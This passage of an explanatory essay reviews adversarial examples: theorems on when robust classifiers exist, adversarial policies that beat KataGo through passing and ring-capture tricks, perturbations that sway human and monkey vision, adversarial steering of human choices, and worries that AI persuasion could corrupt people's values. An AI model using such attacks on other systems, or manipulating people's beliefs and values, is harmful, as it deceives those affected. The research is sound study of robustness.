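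Shafahi and colleagues agree that the number of dimensions is not the underlying cause. They enlarged MNIST's digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged if ε grows in proportion to the picture's norm. They also compared a network trained on enlarged digits (3,136 numbers each) with one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 numbers each). The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to photographs being more varied than digits, which lowers U.

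They suspect that adversarially trained digit networks are close to the fundamental limit, because their accuracy drops suddenly at a certain ε, as the theorem predicts. But the spheres paper gives a reason to doubt that errors have to be so close. An ordinary MNIST network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3 from the digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set that contained 1% of the digits but was at an average distance of 6.59 from them. No actual network makes its errors in that set, but its existence shows that the geometry of the digits doesn't force errors to be as close as 1.3.

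Researchers have since tried to measure how concentrated real datasets are. They search for the set of errors that an attacker could reach from the fewest pictures within a given budget, then count those pictures. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found a set of errors that an attacker could reach from only 6.3% of pictures, compared with 18.1% for the best set found by an earlier method. An attacker can fool even the best trained networks on a much larger share of pictures, so the paper concludes that concentration is not an important cause of their vulnerability.

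These measurements don't show whether anyone could train such a classifier. Constructing it requires knowing the right answer to every picture and then deliberately misclassifying the chosen ones. The construction shows that robust classifiers are geometrically possible, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build them.

### When robust classifiers exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved a condition that data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can make it err on at most a fraction δ of inputs. If such a classifier exists, at least one class must have at least a fraction 1 − δ of its inputs in a region of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

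An input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside its class's region, but in high dimensions most of a region's volume is near its surface. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and ε is 0.1, the safe part is a ball of radius 0.9, which contains less than one part in 10^140 of the region's volume. The classifier is robust only if nearly all of the class's inputs lie in that smaller ball.

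Having each class concentrated in a small region does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could share the same region, and then even an accurate classifier might be impossible. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to stay apart. Each class k must have a small region S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of class k's inputs may lie within 2ε of another class's region. Under this condition, an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier exists. It assigns each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region, after resolving any overlaps.

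In one of their examples, every point lies on a sphere of radius 1. Half of the points belong to a class concentrated around one pole, and the other half are spread over the rest of the surface. A flat boundary between the two classes is robust, but Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information here because the density has no upper limit.

Both results can be true because they rest on different assumptions about the data. But Pal and colleagues' theorem doesn't generally show how to find the robust classifier, and other researchers have shown that finding one can be computationally hard. In some cases, success depends on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that produces a robust classifier for two concentric spheres. Copying the label of the nearest training example fails on the same task because, with radii of 1 and 1.3, random points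 on the outer sphere are closer to points on the inner sphere (about 1.64 away) than to each other (about 1.84).

### Is human vision an existence proof?

Pal and colleagues cite human vision as a classifier that is very robust, though not perfectly so, to small changes in photographs. If they are right, their theorem implies that natural photographs are concentrated in the required way, and the impossibility results don't rule out an equally robust machine.

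The example is persuasive for the altered panda, which people easily label correctly. But an attacker can follow a network's gradient, which isn't possible with a person. Most of the altered pictures people have seen were made to fool a particular network, and even other networks can resist such attacks, as Szegedy and colleagues' digits showed. We don't know how well people would resist attacks designed for them with the same precision.

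People also supply the labels that determine whether an attack on a photograph succeeds, so they seem robust partly because they are the judges. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can withstand the particular changes that defeat networks, but not that it can withstand every change of the same size.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

The third claim, about how much effort it takes to find errors, depends on what attackers can do in practice. Go is a good test because its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so nobody needs to judge whether a picture still shows a horse or a reply is harmful. Two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, plays far better than any person. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates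 the probability of winning from each position, and a search then explores possible continuations. More "visits" per move mean a longer search.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that KataGo must have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game with about 10^172 possible positions. But they expected them to be hard to find, because KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should already have exposed the easy ones.

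Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It first learned to get KataGo to end the game too early by passing. Under the scoring rules KataGo was configured to use, it then got no points for territory that still contained a few enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

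A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is already superhuman. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

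Human amateurs beat the attacker, which supports treating the result as a deception. KataGo misjudges positions that far weaker players handle correctly, and it does so because an opponent has steered the game towards them. The positions only need to be reachable through legal moves, not close to ordinary ones by any measure of distance.

Finding the ring attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but using it takes almost none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the trick against several other leading programs. The trained attacker transferred less well, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never faced.

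### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attack soon stopped working. But Wang and colleagues trained new attackers that beat the updated versions, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues later did the same in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they alternately trained a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender. The defenders learned to win more than 95% of the time against the attackers they had trained against. The final defender still often lost to the attacker trained after it, and to another attacker that had not taken part in the earlier rounds.

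| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, further training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, further training | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, further training | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
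| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The attack without a ring gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and then exploits a rule against repeating positions. Training it took 6% as much computation as training its victim, and the new ring attack in the last row took less than 5%.

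To test whether the network's design made KataGo vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues replaced its convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer. The new program also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that only plays a copy of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

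The defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation for each gain in win rate against a program trained on ring positions, and they think it plausible that much more such training could make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. The results so far show that attacks are practical against the defences people have tried, but not that they will stay practical.

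### A theorem, an induction or a conjecture?

"Any complex system that classifies can be deceived" is a theorem only if "complex" implies "imperfect" and the attacker may submit any input. Even then, it proves only that an error exists, and that error might be as hard to find as the one bad picture in 10^7,398. The claim that errors lie near most inputs is a theorem when the data are concentrated and the error rate isn't vanishingly small. It is false for data in general, as the perfect network for the two spheres shows. For photographs, it is an observation about the networks people have built so far, and the measurements of concentration suggest that better ones could exist.

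The claim that matters most to an attacker, that finding an error takes a practical amount of effort, is a generalisation from individual cases. The Go results strengthen it considerably, because Wang and colleagues chose KataGo expecting it to be unusually hard to exploit, and because Tseng and colleagues' defences failed in a setting that favours the defender. But image networks and Go programs are both neural networks that learned from a finite number of examples, and the attackers could test their ideas on a copy of the system. The evidence supports the claim much less strongly for systems that are built in other ways or that attackers cannot copy or query freely.

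A proof that a network keeps its label within a given budget, like the one for the MNIST network described earlier, means that no amount of computation would help an attacker who has to stay within that budget. Such proofs cover only small changes, but they are enough to refute a claim about every classifier and every attacker. I would therefore call the general claim a conjecture, well supported for neural networks when attackers have many ways to alter the input, but much less certain for "any complex system".

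## Can people be attacked in the same way?

Researchers can't compute gradients through a brain as they can through a neural network. To attack people, they instead alter a picture until it fools one or more networks, then test whether it also misleads people.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, because a picture that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they added a first layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture as the eye does. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 of 255 levels, which is enough for people to notice.

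Thirty-eight people then classified pictures by pressing one of two buttons, such as "cat" and "dog". Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black and white patterns. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak attack can produce a measurable change in accuracy. The brain also has little time to send signals back to earlier stages of vision, something most image networks cannot do.

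Any noise makes a picture harder to see, so a fall in accuracy would prove little by itself. Elsayed and colleagues therefore used two controls. In the first, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped noise had the same strength and texture but no longer lined up with the image, and it changed the labels of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. In the second, neither of the two answers offered was correct. Someone choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an airplane that the attack had altered towards "dog". If the perturbation acted only as noise, people should have chosen "dog" half the time.

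Participants chose the attacker's class more than half the time for each of the three pairs of classes. When one of the buttons was correct, most of them also did worse on the altered pictures.

| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with flipped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

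The perturbations therefore seem to contain something that both networks and people treat as a sign of the attacker's class. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people in each group. They estimate a fairly small effect: the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped noise.

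A hurried viewer has been deceived, in the sense used so far, if a person with more time would have answered correctly. But haste may not explain all the errors. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the participants still mislabelled 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concede that some of the noise may have covered details that people need. An attacker could get the same result by smudging the picture in the right place.

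### Longer looks and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for example an omelette with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds they had to say which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

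With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the pictures chose that version 85.3% of the time. Across all sizes of change, the effect on people was about 5 to 7 percentage points.

The odd question about omelettes rules out explanations that simpler tests leave open. In another experiment, people compared two altered cat pictures, one made to look more like a cat to networks and the other less, and they may just have preferred the sharper picture. In a third, they compared an attack with its mirror image and could have chosen whichever version looked more distorted, although a separate check suggested that they had not. Neither explanation fits the omelette results, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures when the question changed.

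This is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivities, but it doesn't show that anyone was deceived. Neither omelette is a cat, so neither choice is an error. When people had to label single altered pictures, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 levels.

The kind of network used as the stand-in also matters. People generally found pictures more convincing when the attack came from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of an image, than from a convolutional one. The self-attention network's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, which may explain the difference, since people rely heavily on shape.

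### Changing what people report seeing

Adversarially trained networks make much more effective stand-ins. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used them to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no flashing patterns afterwards, and could choose among all nine animals.

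The main comparisons used an L2 budget of at most 30. Each photograph had 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so a change of 30, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.077, or 20 of 255 levels. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. Random noise of size 30 hardly affects what people recognise, and most researchers had assumed that people would resist any other change of that size.

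At this budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. Attacks on an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect on people. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) still states that even noticeable noise doesn't fool people under natural viewing conditions, but Gaziv and colleagues' results support this only for attacks on ordinary networks.

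Adversarial training probably makes the difference because it teaches the network to ignore many of the small patterns that people also ignore. To raise the network's probability for "bird", the attacker then has to add something that looks more like part of a bird.

It is less clear that the people were deceived. Their answers changed little when the viewing time ranged from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste alone does not explain them. If people with unlimited time would also say that an altered dog photograph shows a bird, then the attack has changed the right answer by the standard of human judgement, as happened with the horse that Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers no longer recognised.

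But the animal in front of the camera was still a dog, so someone who uses the picture as evidence of what was there would be deceived, as with any doctored photograph. Gaziv and colleagues count errors against the original label, so their 90% doesn't show how many of the pictures a careful viewer would still recognise as the original animal.

### How good are the stand-ins?

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether adversarially trained networks classify pictures the way people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such networks disagreed. One network might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

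Each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average has to be 50% however closely the networks match people, because a person who must choose between two networks' conflicting labels always agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment shows that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

Seventeen adversarially trained networks that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Attacks designed on such networks will therefore target some weaknesses that people don't have, and will probably miss some that they do. For this reason, Gaziv and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on human vulnerability.

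Reznik and colleagues also point out that individual people may have their own weaknesses, which are hard to find because researchers cannot attack one person's vision directly. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by fitting networks to individuals. Eighteen people each labelled 500 ambiguous handwritten digits, and the researchers adjusted a separate network to predict each person's answers. For pairs of people, they then generated digits that one person's network classified as, say, a 3 and the other's as a 7.

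The share of digits on which the two people split between the intended answers rose by only about 3 percentage points from the first round. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12 points. The attack exploited differences between the individuals, but only a little. Because the digits were ambiguous by design, it would also be hard to say which person was wrong.

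### Attacks on single neurons

Researchers can get much closer to a direct attack in monkeys by recording from electrodes in the brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. They began with an adversarially trained network as a rough model of the sites. Each day they used the model to design pictures that should change a site's activity as much as possible, showed these to the monkey, and refitted the model to the recorded responses.

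After six days of this, the smallest attacks, with an L2 size of 1, changed the sites' activity 2.7 times as much as they had on the second day.

Guo and colleagues compared the monkey's neurons with units near the output of several networks, measuring each change in activity against the normal variation between pictures. Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, while units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The true gap between the neurons and the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because the attacks on the networks used their exact parameters while the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model.

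Each site responds strongly to some classes of picture and weakly to others. A change with an average size of 4 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its weakest class as strongly as it normally did to pictures from its strongest class. With a change of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their strongest classes.

But the experiment doesn't show that tiny changes would fool a monkey, let alone a person. The monkey didn't have to classify anything, and the brain combines signals from many neurons, so it might still recognise the dog when a few of them respond strangely. The experiment does rule out one simple explanation for human robustness, that neurons this far into the visual system don't respond to tiny changes.

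*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with three monkeys. Nearly imperceptible changes to pictures raised the activity of chosen neurons while disturbing their neighbours much less. The method also worked when the pictures changed about five times a second, to imitate eye movements. However, the researchers first had to spend a day recording the same neurons' responses to other pictures, and their model predicted that no single perturbation would work on every picture. An attacker using this method would therefore need electrodes in the victim's brain and a new calculation for each image.

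The evidence for people comes from brain scans, which are much coarser. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares robust and ordinary networks as models of existing scans, and favours the robust ones. But it notes that no one knows how such targeted noise affects activity in the scanned regions.

### Can people read pictures made for machines?

*Can you hear me now?* (2020) describes adversarial errors as the most striking reported difference between human and machine perception. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued that the difference is smaller than it looks. They showed people pictures that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the networks' labels.

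In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of the abstract patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a random label from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most people still did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob labelled "bagel".

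Zhou and Firestone then offered all 48 labels at once. The network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% by chance. People gave similar answers when asked simply "What is this?" In another experiment, the pictures looked like television static, and 81% of people did better than chance at matching them to the network's labels.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across people and pictures. They think people made educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, and from the short list of possible answers. If the choice is between "bagel" and "pinwheel", a golden colour may be enough. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, agreement fell to near chance. Even when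 several networks confidently gave a picture the same label, people seldom chose it.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the results are counted. Zhou and Firestone often report the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. With 48 possible labels, guessing gives the network's answer about 2% of the time, so someone who chose that answer 10% of the time would count as better than chance while disagreeing with the network on 90% of the patterns.

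Both results could be right, because people can find some resemblance between a picture and a suggested label without seeing the thing the label names. Someone who guesses that a computer labelled a striped pattern "baseball" hasn't mistaken it for a baseball. The dispute is therefore about how much people and networks have in common, and neither side has shown that these pictures deceive people.

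### Steering people's choices

Attacks on people need not involve altered pictures. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, attacked the way people learn from experience. They first recorded people doing a simple task and trained a network to predict each person's next choice from the earlier ones. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices. Finally, they used the adversary on real people, with the first network tracking what each person was likely to do next.

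In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which options would earn one. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both options overall, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. People chose the target about 70% of the time. The adversary could create this preference by placing the other option's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose it, so that they never saw most of those rewards.

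This comes close to deception in the ordinary sense. A person who concludes that one option gives rewards more often is wrong, and a judge who could see the complete list of rewards would know it. Every reward people saw was real, and the adversary misled them only by controlling which rewards they saw.

In the second task, people had to press a button when they saw one symbol and do nothing when they saw another. When the adversary controlled the order of the symbols, people made almost 25% more errors than when the order was random. Each symbol had an obvious right response, but people who made errors need not have believed anything false. Someone who has just pressed the button many times in a row may press it once too often and realise the mistake immediately. Causing such an error counts as deception only in the minimal sense that applies to classifiers.

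In the third task, people invested money with a partner over several rounds. The investment grew, and the partner, played by the adversary, decided how much to give back. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to make both players' earnings equal. Both succeeded. The second version shows that steering someone's choices differs from deceiving them. It used a model of the investor to steer their choices, but an investor who ended up with a fair share might have no reason to call the result a mistake.

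### Persuasion without a false belief

The same question arises when a machine persuades people by talking to them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

A donation doesn't show that the donor believes anything false. Suppose a canvasser accurately explains what a charity does, and a listener who had never heard of it gives £20. The canvasser has changed the listener's behaviour on purpose, but a trusted judge would find no error. If the canvasser instead claims the charity runs a hospital that doesn't exist, the canvasser has deceived the listener, even if the conversation was no more persuasive.

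Many cases lie between these two. A canvasser might mention the charity's one successful project and leave out nine failures. Everything the canvasser says is true, but the listener may conclude that the charity usually succeeds, much as people in the reward task drew a false conclusion from real rewards. To find out how often persuasion works by deception, researchers would have to ask people what they believe after the conversation and compare their answers with the facts, because the amount of money raised doesn't show whether anyone was deceived.

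### Older deceptions

People and animals deceived each other's senses long before neural networks existed. A harmless hoverfly has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, so a bird that avoids wasps may leave it alone. The bird acts as the classifier, and it makes an error that a closer look could correct. But the stripes evolved because birds mistook striped flies for wasps, not because anyone designed them, so mimicry meets the condition about purpose only if we count evolution as an attacker. A soldier who paints a tank to look like the surrounding trees does meet the condition, because the soldier intends to deceive.

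Optical illusions are closer to the altered panda, because people make them to produce an error. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, treats them as forerunners of adversarial examples, except that people craft illusions by hand while a program generates the attacks on networks. The Thatcher illusion is a face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down. It looks grotesque when the face is upright, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. People can also miss large inconsistencies in a scene's lighting, shadows and reflections, as *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) describes.

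These cases show that many people share the same perceptual weaknesses, and that an attacker can sometimes find them without a model of the brain. But finding them takes time, and nobody has a general method for turning any photograph into an illusion of whatever they choose. Gaziv and colleagues' attack comes closest so far.

### Where the parallel weakens

An attacker can test a copy of a network millions of times without changing it. A person labelling one picture every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 70 days to label a million. They would also get tired, remember earlier pictures and perhaps become suspicious, so the attacker would no longer be testing the same classifier.

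This protects individuals better than it protects populations. A company with millions of users can show each user one of several versions of a message and learn which version works best. It would learn little about any particular person, but it doesn't need to if many people share the same weakness.

People can also look again, which helps when a picture was shown for only 63 milliseconds but doesn't correct every deception. Two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them. The person avoids the error by trusting the ruler over their eyes, but a digit classifier with only one input and ten possible labels cannot make this kind of check.

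Asking other people helps most when their errors differ. If an attack exploits one person's way of reading digits, a friend will probably notice the mistake. But a vote can make things worse if everyone shares the weakness. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people choosing between two versions of a picture picked the attacker's version 52% of the time for the smallest changes tested. If 1,001 people each chose independently at that rate, the attacker's version would win the vote about 90% of the time.

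The calculation assumes that people would otherwise be evenly divided. When nearly everyone can see that a photograph shows a dog, a bias of two percentage points will not change the majority's answer. Small attacks on shared weaknesses matter most for close decisions, which are often ones where people disagree about the right answer.

### When there is no right answer to miss

*Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), an Alignment Forum post by Wei Dai, applies the idea of adversarial examples to human values. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI system might present people with unfamiliar situations or arguments that corrupt their values, even if nobody intended this.

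If an attack makes someone call a dog a bird, we can confirm the error by checking the animal. It is harder to say what the error is when a conversation makes someone care less about privacy and more about convenience, because there may be no fact that makes the new preference wrong. Someone who thinks that a person's values are whatever they currently hold could say that the conversation changed the right answer along with the person's judgement, so there was nothing to be deceived about.

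One way to judge whether a changed preference is the result of an attack is to compare it with the old one. This applies the prediction-change definition to people, and it has the same fault, because it counts every change as a successful attack, even when a student comes to love opera after a good course. Another way is to ask whether the person would endorse the change after learning how it came about and having time to think. The student probably would, but someone might not if they discovered that a company had tested thousands of messages to find the one that made people similar to them stop caring about privacy.

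Under this test, a person can be wrong by their own standards, so it doesn't require a fact about which values are correct. But the test can fail if the attack also changes what the person endorses on reflection, because the judge has then changed along with the victim and will approve of the new values. People who knew the person beforehand may object, but they may also just have different values. So "deception" may not be the right word for deep changes in values, even when there is good reason to worry about manipulation.

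Some preferences rest on factual beliefs, and for these the ordinary conditions are enough. A voter who rejects a politician because of a forged document has made a mistake that evidence can expose. Elsayed and colleagues raise a harder possibility, that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues argue for taking this seriously because, although the effect on any one viewer may be weak, a program can produce altered pictures on a very large scale, and viewers may dismiss the changes as harmless noise.

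Nobody in these experiments judged trustworthiness, and the researchers say they don't know whether an attack could influence that judgment. A face has no correct level of apparent trustworthiness, so a voter who finds the altered photograph more appealing hasn't misread it. The voter may still be mistaken about why they prefer the candidate. Most people would not accept barely visible noise as a reason to vote for someone, so they could reject its influence if they learned of it, even though no one could tell them which candidate was the right choice.
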